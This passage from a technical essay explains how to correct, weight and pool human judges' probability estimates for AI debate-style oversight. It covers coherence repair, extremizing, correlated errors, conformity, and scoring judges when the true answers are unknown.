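Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the theorem to every continuous proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic one. The repair must then use a distance measure that matches the rule. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to "the drug helps", 0.2 to "it makes no difference" and 0.02 to "it does harm". The nearest coherent set by squared distance is 0.85, 0.15 and 0. This change cannot worsen the Brier score, but if the drug does harm, the logarithmic score becomes infinitely bad. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a repair that minimises binary KL-divergence, the distance that matches the logarithmic score. It gives about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.013.

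When a set includes conditional probabilities, moving the answers to the nearest coherent set can increase their error. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to random assignment, 0.5 to enough patients staying if assignment was random, and 0.5 to both being true. The first two answers imply 0.25 for the third. Because the third answer must equal the product of the first two, the coherent sets form a curved surface instead of a convex shape. The nearest point on it is about 0.59, 0.59 and 0.35. If both conditions hold, this correction raises the summed squared error from 0.75 to 0.76.

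*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) sets out a modified form of de Finetti's result that still holds. A conditional probability counts toward the score only when its condition is true, and for any incoherent set, some coherent set then scores better. In this example, the set 0.6, 0.62 and 0.372 would score better, but it is not the nearest coherent set. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking how likely it is that both conditions are true and calculating the conditional probability themselves.

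### The cost of long arguments

An exact repair becomes impractical as the number of subclaims grows. With *n* basic subclaims there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and a general method needs a variable for each. Twenty subclaims have about a million combinations, and the 66 studies in the drug example have about 7 × 10¹⁹. Even checking whether a set of answers is coherent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

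Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed correcting all of a panel's estimates at once by finding the coherent set of probabilities nearest to them. Their program took hours on a panel of reasonable size. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, sped this up by correcting one small group of related statements at a time, such as *A*, *B* and "*A* and *B*", and cycling through the groups until the probabilities converged. No step can worsen the total Brier score. The new method took about ten seconds on 1,598 distinct statements about share prices.

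The shortcut can miss contradictions that span several groups. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three explanations for a trial's result and 0 to any two of them being true together. Each pair is coherent on its own, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and the total for mutually exclusive explanations can't exceed 1.

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five existing collections of forecasts. Each person had judged ten simple statements and 24 that joined two of them with "and" or "or". The table gives average Brier scores:

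| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person repaired | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.220 |

The theorem guarantees that repairing each person's answers improves these scores, so only the size of the gain is informative. On share prices and on house prices and pollution, people still scored worse after individual repair than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

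The individual repair also widened the gap between the average probabilities of true and false statements, from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices. The theorem does not guarantee this, but the wider gap is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the repair could widen it even for someone who was guessing. The repair tends to lower the probabilities of "and" statements, which are true less often, and raise those of "or" statements, which are true more often.

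Later work has used larger or incomplete sets of estimates. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applies a version of the repair to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about a US presidential election. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* deals with experts who skip some questions, as debate judges would if each saw only part of an argument.

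### Intelligence analysts and random numbers

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) tested this correction on 50 British analysts. They read about a fictional region with four tribes and learned twelve facts about one inhabitant, such as age and language. They then estimated the probability that this person belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.54 for analysts who worked in their own way and 1.77 for those who used analysis of competing hypotheses, a structured technique that intelligence agencies teach.

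The researchers calculated the correct probabilities by treating the twelve facts as independent clues. This table gives the average distance from those probabilities. The last row is calculated from the correct probabilities:

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
| Analysts' answers, repaired | 0.15 |
| Repaired, then averaged over all 50 analysts | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
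| Random numbers, repaired | 0.21 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.14 |

The repair cut the analysts' error by 35%, but it cut the error of random numbers by almost exactly as much. Most of the gain came from making the four probabilities add up to 1 instead of 1.54, which usually brings them closer to the right answers. After the repair, a typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than a guess of 25% for every tribe.

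In a later experiment, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) also found that structured techniques did not improve accuracy, while making the answers consistent and averaging them improved it greatly.

The order of averaging and repair can affect the result, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) discusses. Suppose one judge gives a probability of 0.6 to random assignment and 0.8 to random assignment with enough patients staying, and another gives 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are 0.7 and 0.7, which need no repair. Repairing the first judge's answers before averaging gives 0.75 and 0.65.

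### Giving more weight to coherent judges

The size of the repair can also serve as a sign of how far to trust a judge. In coherence weighting, organisers repair each judge's answers and then take an average in which consistent judges count for more. One common formula is

weight = e^(−*β* × distance),

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes and *β* sets how heavily to penalise inconsistency. In the study of British analysts, *β* was 5. Someone who gave the four tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would be 0.1 from the nearest coherent set and get a weight of 0.61. Someone who answered 0.5 four times would get 0.08. In that study, coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weights.

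Coherence weighting worked better on the general-knowledge questions in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013). For each of 60 topics, 58 students judged the probability of related statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the answers and found that coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. The reduction was up to 38.0% on a different task, in which people could calculate the right answers from statistics they were given. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula, *β* and group size.

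On the quiz, weighting helped most when the related statements were far apart. People who know that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1 however the statements are spaced, while people who are guessing tend to forget their earlier answers. When the statements appear together, anyone can make the numbers add up. Debate organisers who want to use coherence as a sign of knowledge should therefore scatter related subclaims among others. They should also measure coherence on the topic being debated, because students' consistency on other topics did little to predict their accuracy on a given one.

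People can also be coherent for bad reasons. In the statistical task, four people answered 0.5 to everything, which happened to be perfectly coherent. When inconsistency was penalized heavily, large groups sometimes did worse than smaller ones because they were more likely to include one of these people, who then received most of the weight. Someone certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0, 1 and 1, which is also perfectly coherent. If a dishonest debater completely convinced a judge, that judge would get full weight.

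### Errors that the repair misses or spreads

The theorem compares a judge's repaired answers only with that judge's original answers. A judge who gives 0.9 to a false subclaim and 0.1 to its opposite is coherent, so the repair changes nothing. That judge's summed error is 1.62, more than twice the 0.74 of the judge who said 0.7 and 0.5. For Friedman's security officials, whose probabilities for opposite statements added up to 110%, a repair would lower each answer by about five percentage points and leave most of their overconfidence.

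The guarantee also covers only the total score, so individual answers can get worse. Suppose a judge correctly gives 0.9 to random assignment and 0.9 to enough patients staying, but misreads the third question and gives 0.2 to both being true. The nearest coherent set is 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. If both are true, the total squared error falls from 0.66 to 0.54, but the error on each of the two good answers rises from 0.01 to 0.09. This matters in debate because the last round depends on a single subclaim, and if that subclaim is random assignment, the correction has made the judge's answer to it worse.

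Organisers who doubt the third answer can give changes to it less weight. If changes to it count a tenth as much as changes to the other two, the repaired set is 0.85, 0.85 and 0.70. The guarantee then holds only for a score that uses the same weights. If both subclaims turn out to be false, the repair raises the unweighted summed error from 1.66 to about 1.94.

### If the inconsistency is random noise

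Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.7 that study 17 is sound and 0.5 that it is unsound. The second answer implies a probability of 0.5 that the study is sound, so correcting the inconsistency amounts to averaging two answers to the same question. If the answers differ only because of random error, asking the judge the same question twice and averaging the answers could work just as well.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that much inconsistency is of this kind. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those that fit, but they misread each case with a small probability *d*. If *p* is the estimate a person would give without errors, the average estimate is

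(1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*.

The errors pull estimates toward 0.5, but they cancel in some combinations of estimates. The model predicts that Pr(*A*) + Pr(*B*) − Pr(*A* and *B*) − Pr(*A* or *B*) will average zero, as the laws of probability require. In two experiments, the average was very close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased.

If the model is right, neither repair nor averaging removes the pull toward 0.5. With *d* = 0.1, a judge whose error-free estimate is 0.9 will say 0.82 on average, and 0.18 for the opposite. These add up to 1, so the repair doesn't change them, and averaging repeated answers only gives a more precise estimate of 0.82. In the earlier 20-step argument, this pull would lower the conclusion's probability from 0.82 to about 0.10. To correct for it, organisers would need a calibration formula like the one used for Judge B.

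The model also predicts some inconsistency that averaging can't remove. When people judge *n* alternatives that exclude one another, the sum of their answers should exceed their answer for "one of these is true" by (*n* − 1) × *d* on average. For four tribes that cover every possibility, the total should average 1 + 2*d*. The analysts' total of 1.54 would require *d* = 0.27, which is not a small error rate, so this kind of noise probably isn't the whole explanation. If *d* is the same for every question, the model also can't explain why people sometimes rate "*A* and *B*" as more likely than *A* on average. Crupi and Tentori (2016) dispute that noise accounts for the well-known biases in probability judgment.

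*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) treats the pull toward 0.5 as a sensible adjustment instead of an error. It proposes that people imagine a few cases and then move their estimates toward 0.5, because a few cases are poor evidence. For example, someone might imagine one throw in a fairground game, in which the ball hits a coconut and knocks it down. Simple counting gives a probability of 1 for a hit, 1 for a hit that knocks the coconut down and 0 for a hit that doesn't. Adding one imaginary case for and one against each statement changes these to 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Even so, these estimates are more reasonable than certainty after one throw.

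This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, which implies that some coherent set is better, but not that every coherent set is. The coherent set nearest to the hedged estimates is about 0.78, 0.56 and 0.22, and it has a lower summed squared error than they do whatever happens to the coconut.

Organisers can find out whether inconsistencies come from random or systematic error by asking judges the same related questions several times, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. If the averaged probabilities are consistent, organisers can use them instead of correcting the original set, though this takes more of the judges' time. If the averages for four alternatives still add up to 1.54 instead of 1, correcting them removes an error that further repetition would not.

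## Combining the probabilities of several judges

Organisers can ask several judges about the same subclaim and combine their probabilities. Averaging cancels much of the random error in their answers, but the average is usually too close to 50%, even when every judge is perfectly calibrated.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose half of all subclaims of a certain kind are true, and two calibrated judges each give 0.7 to one of them. If both judges relied on the same page, the second answer adds nothing and the right probability is 0.7. If they relied on independent evidence, each judge's evidence multiplies the odds of truth by 7/3. Together they multiply the odds by 49/9, which gives a probability of about 0.84, while averaging the two answers still gives 0.7.

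Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. For example, suppose two calibrated judges have independent evidence and always say either 0.7 or 0.3. When both say 0.7, 84% of the subclaims are true, and when both say 0.3, 16% are. The average is right only when the judges disagree and it comes to 0.5.

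*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. The first is that the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1. Suppose the right odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and two judges err by a factor of four in opposite directions, one saying 36 to 1 and the other 2.25 to 1. Their probabilities are 0.97 and 0.69, which average 0.83. Averaging the log odds instead gives exactly 0.9.

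The second cause is that each judge allows for their own ignorance, but the group knows more than any one member. If half the judges have good reason to say 0.9 and the others know nothing and say 0.5, the average is 0.7. Averaging log odds gives 0.75, which is still too low.

### Pushing the pooled probability outward

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. A common formula multiplies the average log odds by a factor *d*:

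pooled log odds = *d* × average of the judges' log odds.

Setting *d* = 1 gives log-odds averaging, and setting *d* to the number of judges treats all their evidence as independent. In the two-judge example, *d* = 1 gives 0.7 and *d* = 2 gives 0.84. If the judges share some of their evidence, the right *d* is usually between 1 and the number of judges.

This formula pushes away from 0.5, which is a mistake when the base rate is far from 0.5. Suppose 95% of subclaims are true, and two judges with independent evidence each give 0.9 to one of them. Both have found some reason for doubt, so the pooled probability should be below 0.9. Doubling the log odds raises it to 0.99. A better formula measures the distance from the log odds of the base rate, *b*:

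pooled log odds = *b* + *d* × (average log odds − *b*).

With *d* = 2, this gives 0.81, the correct answer. The difference matters for long arguments, where most steps are nearly certain.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) also defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate. It shows that shared evidence reduces the need for extremizing and can even make the average too extreme. One of its models applies to two judges who estimate the chance that the next patient on a drug will recover, and who start out considering every recovery rate equally likely. Both know of the same patient who recovered. The first judge also knows of a patient who did not recover, and the second knows of another who did. Their correct estimates are 1/2 and 3/4, which average 0.625. Someone who knew about all three patients would estimate 0.6.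 The average is too high because it counts the shared patient twice.

### Gains in forecasting tournaments

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared ways to pool the forecasts of more than 2,000 people in the project's first year. Extremizing the average helped most, and giving more weight to people with high scores on tests of intelligence, knowledge and numeracy helped least. The researchers chose the extremizing factor by analysing the tournament's own forecasts and settled on a value between 3 and 4, which turns an average of 0.7 into at least 0.93. They did not expect this range to suit every question, and noted that extremizing may be unnecessary when all forecasters agree.

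Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a one-parameter formula to forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. The formula did better than several widely used methods for combining forecasts.

A factor that researchers choose after seeing the outcomes may work less well on new questions. Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, therefore tried a factor from a theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. They looked for the factor that does best in the worst case, assuming that each additional expert contributes less new information than the last. For large groups it approaches √3, or about 1.73. Sevilla tested it on 899 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better:

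| Pooling method | All forecasts equal | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Pushed from 0.5, factor fitted afterwards (about 1.5) | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Pushed from 0.5, factor from the theorem | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Pushed from the base rate of 0.36, factor from the theorem | 0.120 | 0.106 |

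The theoretical factor did as well as the fitted one. The last row has an unfair advantage because it uses the base rate of 0.36, which nobody knew until the questions had closed. The theorem concerns estimates of quantities, and applying it to log odds was Sevilla's own step. Neyman advised choosing the factor from data, and suspected that it should be smaller when forecasters differ less, since they probably share more information.

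*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used four years of Good Judgment forecasts to study why pooling works. For untrained people forecasting alone, 30 days before a question closed, averaging improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing random error, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and discarding information, for a net improvement of 0.05. Averaging on a scale much like log odds avoided most of that loss. For superforecasters, the choice of method made little difference.

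### Weighting and correcting individual judges

Organisers who know how well each judge has done can give better judges more weight. In the formula that Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested, one part of a forecaster's weight is

(1 − average Brier score)^*ν*,

where *ν* controls how strongly past accuracy counts. (Another part rewards frequent updating.) Three judges with Brier scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 get weights of 38%, 33% and 29% when *ν* is 1, and 72%, 22% and 6% when *ν* is 10. A large *ν* can be risky if the scores come from short tests, which partly measure luck.

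The researchers fitted these weights on all questions except one, predicted that one, and repeated this for every question. They tested a correction to the pooled forecast in the same way. The correction applied a linear function on the transformed scale, which shifted the forecast and made it more or less extreme. The correction alone did about as well as any combination that also weighted forecasters or favoured recent forecasts. However, it could add random error to long-range forecasts, probably because it treated noise as information.

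Another approach is to correct each judge before pooling. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, did this for estimates of quantities. Each expert gives a low value *L*, a middle value *R* and a high value *U*, and should expect the truth to fall between *L* and *U* 90% of the time. The corrected values are

- middle: *R*\* = *βR*
- low: *L*\* = *R*\* − *α*ₗ(*R* − *L*)
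- high: *U*\* = *R*\* + *α*ᵤ(*U* − *R*).

If *α*ₗ or *α*ᵤ is above 1, the expert's range was too narrow on that side. Bayesian estimation starts with a wide spread of possible values for *α*ₗ, *α*ᵤ and *β* and narrows it using the expert's past estimates.

The test data came from seven experts who estimated how many tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. For one expert, 18 of the 26 true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, when only two or three should have done so. The model widened this expert's next range from 572–865 to 2–1,490.

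A second version of the model treats the experts as members of a population, so that each expert's record helps to correct the others. It can even correct a new expert, for example by widening a range of 400–500 to 38–1,202.

For yes-or-no subclaims, organisers can use the straight line in log odds described earlier, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) presents as a widely used correction for individual forecasts. They can borrow information across judges here too. Suppose the slope of this line averages 0.5 across judges, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new judge's slope, estimated from their first answers, is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best estimate of the slope is 0.58, because the judge's short record gets a fifth of the weight. A probability of 0.9 from this judge then becomes 0.78, rather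 than the 0.88 that a slope of 0.9 would give.

Judges who know about the correction may try to cancel it. If organisers turn 0.9 into 0.8, a judge who wants them to use 0.9 will report something higher. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote Leonard Savage's warning that expert and analyst may then be "on the escalator to perdition", and admit they have no strong answer to it. Organisers can at least pay judges according to the probabilities they reported, not the corrected ones, so that judges don't earn more by exaggerating.

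### Estimating judges' accuracy without known answers

All of these corrections need subclaims with known answers. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, estimate the truth of the claims and the habits of the judges together, from the ratings alone:

1. Give each claim a provisional probability of being true.
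2. Work out how often each person's ratings fall in each fifth of the scale, separately for claims that are probably true and probably false.
3. Use these habits to recalculate the probability of every claim.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For example, if someone gives ratings above 0.8 to 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones, such a rating doubles the odds that a claim is true. If someone gives these ratings equally often to true and false claims, they have no effect on the odds. The method can even count a person's high ratings as evidence against a claim, if that person has given them more often to false claims than to true ones.

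To test it, the researchers had 376 Americans rate the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. People had 20 seconds for each claim. The table shows how often each method put a claim on the correct side of 0.5:

| Method | Ratings per claim | Claims with known answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | None | 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | None | About 70% |
| Average probability | 100 | None | About 75% |
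| Average log odds | 50 or more | None | About 77% |
| Average log odds, each person corrected | 50 or more | 600 | About 82% |
| Joint estimation | 50 or more | None | About 83% |

Correcting everyone with the same formula did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from correcting each person separately. Joint estimation was as accurate as individual correction and did not require knowing any of the correct answers.

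However, its probabilities were overconfident. The method assumes that people's ratings of a claim are independent once we know whether the claim is true, so it counts shared evidence many times. Stinson and colleagues fixed this by fitting a correction on about 100 claims with known answers, and the corrected probabilities were well calibrated on 950 other claims. The method therefore needs no known answers to sort claims into true and false, but it still needs some to produce calibrated probabilities.

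The method also has to assume that most people lean toward the correct answer, since swapping "true" and "false" throughout would fit the ratings equally well. And it assumes that each person has the same habits on every topic. Stinson and colleagues warn that someone could build up a good record and then mislead the group about a few chosen claims. In debate, honest judges could mislead the group by accident if a debater finds the few subclaims that usually reliable judges get wrong. Collecting enough ratings is another obstacle. At two minutes per subclaim, 1,200 ratings would take each judge 40 hours.

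### Errors that judges share

If 100 people were each right 62% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. In Stinson and colleagues' experiment, majority votes were right only about 70% of the time, because many people got the same claims wrong.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each of *n* judges has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The sum of the errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives

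variance of the average error = *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

With independent errors, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. The group is therefore worth as much as this many independent judges:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For 25 judges whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 25/8.2, or about 3.

| Judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
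| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is generally equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth more than any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.3. Organisers may therefore gain more by choosing judges with different training, or by showing judges different evidence, than by enlarging the panel.

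A bias that all judges share adds its square to the expected squared error of their average estimate, however many judges there are. Suppose judges rate a kind of subclaim 0.1 too high on average, and their other errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.3. The expected squared error is 0.050 for one judge and 0.023 for 25, and it approaches 0.022 as more judges are added. The shared bias accounts for 0.010 of that limit and the correlated errors for 0.012.

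Extremizing makes a shared error worse. Suppose every judge reads the same polished argument and gives 0.8 to subclaims of which only 60% are true. A factor of 1.5 raises the pooled probability to 0.89, and a factor of 3 raises it to 0.98. Debate judges usually read the same transcript, so they have less separate evidence than forecasters who do their own research, and may need a factor near or below 1. Organisers should fit the factor on subclaims that debaters have argued in front of similar judges, rather than taking it from a forecasting tournament.

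### Discussion before pooling

Judges can also exchange reasons before they give their final probabilities. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes combining judgments through group interaction from combining them with a formula. The two approaches can be used together.

In the Good Judgment Project, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to online teams of 15 to 20 people, who explained their forecasts to each other. The teams did significantly better. Another group, who saw the distribution of other people's forecasts but could not discuss them, also did better than the people who worked alone. The best results came from pooling the teams' forecasts, with more weight on recent forecasts and on people with better test scores, and then extremizing the result. Extremizing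 apparently helped because the teams had not shared everything they knew.

The way the teams worked may have protected them from conformity, in which people follow one another instead of the evidence. Members wrote at different times, which limited the influence of senior or talkative people, and everyone still gave their own forecast. The researchers did not compare this with meetings in person. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues expected some teams to suffer from conformity but did not measure it separately.

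Conformity could make a group's average much less accurate. Suppose ten judges have independent errors, and nine of them move halfway toward the first person to speak. The first speaker's error then has 55% of the weight in the average error, and the average is only about as accurate as that of three independent judges. Yet the group would look more reliable because its members agree more closely. If everyone moved halfway toward the group's average instead, the average would not change.

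Discussion is most useful when judges know different facts or have noticed different flaws, and when the others can check what they report. The others can check a judge's claim that half the patients left the trial by looking at the page, but they can do little except defer to a judge who only says that the study seems weak. When judges have all read the same transcript and have nothing new to point out, talking may only raise their confidence, as it did after the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

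Organisers can reduce conformity by collecting probabilities privately, circulating the reasons without names, and then collecting probabilities privately again. They can compare the two rounds on subclaims with known answers. If the judges' probabilities moved closer together but the pooled probability became no more accurate, sharing reasons produced agreement without adding knowledge, and the first round is the better one to pool.

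## Scoring judgments when the true answer is unknown

Irving's proposal for tolerating human error assumes that people get at most a small fraction *ε* of questions wrong. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers.

Irving gave two replies. First, organisers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on expert teams with plenty of time. Comparing judges with these teams gives some idea of *ε*, but organisers must also know which set of questions the fraction covers, and Irving called that hard. Second, organisers could choose *ε* by raising the assumed error rate until the protocol stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

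Under the second reply, organisers choose how much error the protocol tolerates but don't measure how often judges are wrong. Suppose debates stay useful up to an assumed error rate of 3%, but judges are wrong on 8% of the subclaims that reach them. Organisers will settle on 3% and see no sign that the actual rate is higher.

The first reply measures error, but the expert teams make mistakes too. Suppose judges are wrong on 5% of subclaims and the expert team on 3%. If their mistakes are independent, the two will disagree on 7.7% of subclaims. If the team is wrong only where the judges are, the two will disagree on 2%, and the judges will look more accurate than they are.

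Calibration is hard to measure when the true answer is unknown, because the usual scores compare a probability with an outcome. Consistency among a judge's answers is only indirect evidence of accuracy. Organisers can either find out whether some subclaims are true or score judges against one another.

### Checking some of the answers

Organisers can hide subclaims with known answers among the others, as with the accuracy bonus described earlier. If one subclaim in ten has a known answer, a $5 bonus on each of those gives the same average incentive as a 50-cent bonus on every subclaim.

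This method rewards accuracy itself, but it needs subclaims that somebody has settled and that judges can't look up. Subclaims that can be settled may also be easier than the rest. Judges who learn to recognise them, perhaps because they all come from older papers, can save their effort for them. The method can also require many settled subclaims, since organisers would need to see about 300 right answers in a row to be 95% sure that judges are wrong on fewer than 1% of subclaims.

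Known answers help even when each person gives only one rating and so has no track record. Stinson and colleagues used 100 claims with known answers to fit a formula based on the average and spread of people's ratings. With 75 ratings per claim, the formula put about 83% of new claims on the correct side of 0.5. With 25 ratings or fewer, it had no clear advantage over simpler methods.

Another option is to check real subclaims from debates. Judges rate all the subclaims, organisers then draw a random sample, and a panel of experts takes as long as it needs to settle each one in the sample. Since judges can't predict which subclaims the panel will check, they have reason to rate every one carefully. This method takes a lot of expert time. If three experts each spend two days on a subclaim, 300 subclaims take 1,800 working days. Another drawback is that judges score best by predicting the panel's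 verdicts, even when those verdicts are wrong.

### Correcting for a panel that makes mistakes

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to remove the effect of such mistakes from the average score. Let *S*(*p*, 1) be the judge's loss for stating *p* if the subclaim is true, and *S*(*p*, 0) the loss if it is false. The panel rejects a true subclaim with probability *e*₁ and accepts a false one with probability *e*₀. The aim is to find two replacement scores, *R*(*p*, 1) for when the panel says "true" and *R*(*p*, 0) for when it says "false", that average out to the right loss in both cases:

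- if the subclaim is true, (1 − *e*₁)*R*(*p*, 1) + *e*₁*R*(*p*, 0) = *S*(*p*, 1)
- if it is false, *e*₀*R*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *e*₀)*R*(*p*, 0) = *S*(*p*, 0).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − *e*₀ and the second by *e*₁, then subtracting, eliminates *R*(*p*, 0). What remains on the left is *R*(*p*, 1) times (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₀) − *e*₁*e*₀, which simplifies to 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁. So

*R*(*p*, 1) = [(1 − *e*₀)*S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁*S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁),

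and in the same way

*R*(*p*, 0) = [(1 − *e*₁)*S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀*S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

With *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₀ = 0.3, the denominator is 0.5. The surrogate score is then 1.4*S*(*p*, 1) − 0.4*S*(*p*, 0) when the panel says "true" and 1.6*S*(*p*, 0) − 0.6*S*(*p*, 1) when it says "false". For a judge who states 0.8, with quadratic loss:

| | Panel says "true" | Panel says "false" | Average if true | Average if false |
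|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the panel as always right | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Surrogate score | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The surrogate averages in the last two columns equal the losses the judge would receive if the truth were known. For example, 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.04. Without the correction, a judge who believes the probability is 0.8 would do best to report 0.70, the chance that this panel says "true".

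The correction makes individual scores much noisier. If the judge's 0.8 is right, the variance of the surrogate score is about five times that of the true score, so organisers need about five times as many subclaims to get the same precision as they would with the true answers. If *e*₁ and *e*₀ were both 0.45, organisers would need more than 150 times as many. If *e*₁ and *e*₀ add up to 1, the panel's answers are unrelated to the truth, so no correction can help.

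The averages are right only if the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's probabilities, both among true subclaims and among false ones. The correction fails if the same misleading argument persuades both the panel and the judge.

### Scoring judges against one another

When no panel is available, another judge's answer can take its place. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Organisers need to know in advance how judges' answers are related. Imagine that 60% of subclaims are true and that each judge independently accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A judge who accepts a subclaim should then expect another judge to accept it 70% of the time, and a judge who rejects it should expect this 45% of the time. Organisers therefore treat "yes" as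 a forecast of 0.70 and "no" as a forecast of 0.45, and score it against the other judge's answer. If the other judges are honest, the expected quadratic losses are:

| What the judge thinks | Loss for saying "yes" | Loss for saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The subclaim is true | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| The subclaim is false | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Answering honestly is the best strategy in both rows. But if all judges say "yes" to everything, each loses only 0.09, compared with an average of about 0.22 when everyone is honest, and no judge can reduce their loss by being the only one to answer differently. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites an experiment in which people settled into dishonest patterns more often than the honest one.

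Peer prediction also fails if the other judge's answer is unrelated to what the first judge knows, because the first judge can then score at least as well by always giving the same answer as by answering honestly. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers economic research with AI agents, cites these weaknesses to explain why an internal reviewer rejected a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading.

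Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require organisers to know how answers are related. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give it. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

and judges earn more for accurate predictions. If 40% of judges call study 17 unsound when the group predicted 25%, those judges score 0.47, while those who call it sound score −0.22. The reason for honesty is that people who hold an opinion should expect it to be more common than others expect. A minority that has found a real flaw can therefore outscore the majority. The method costs an extra question per subclaim, however, and it can't reward anyone for a flaw that no judge has noticed.

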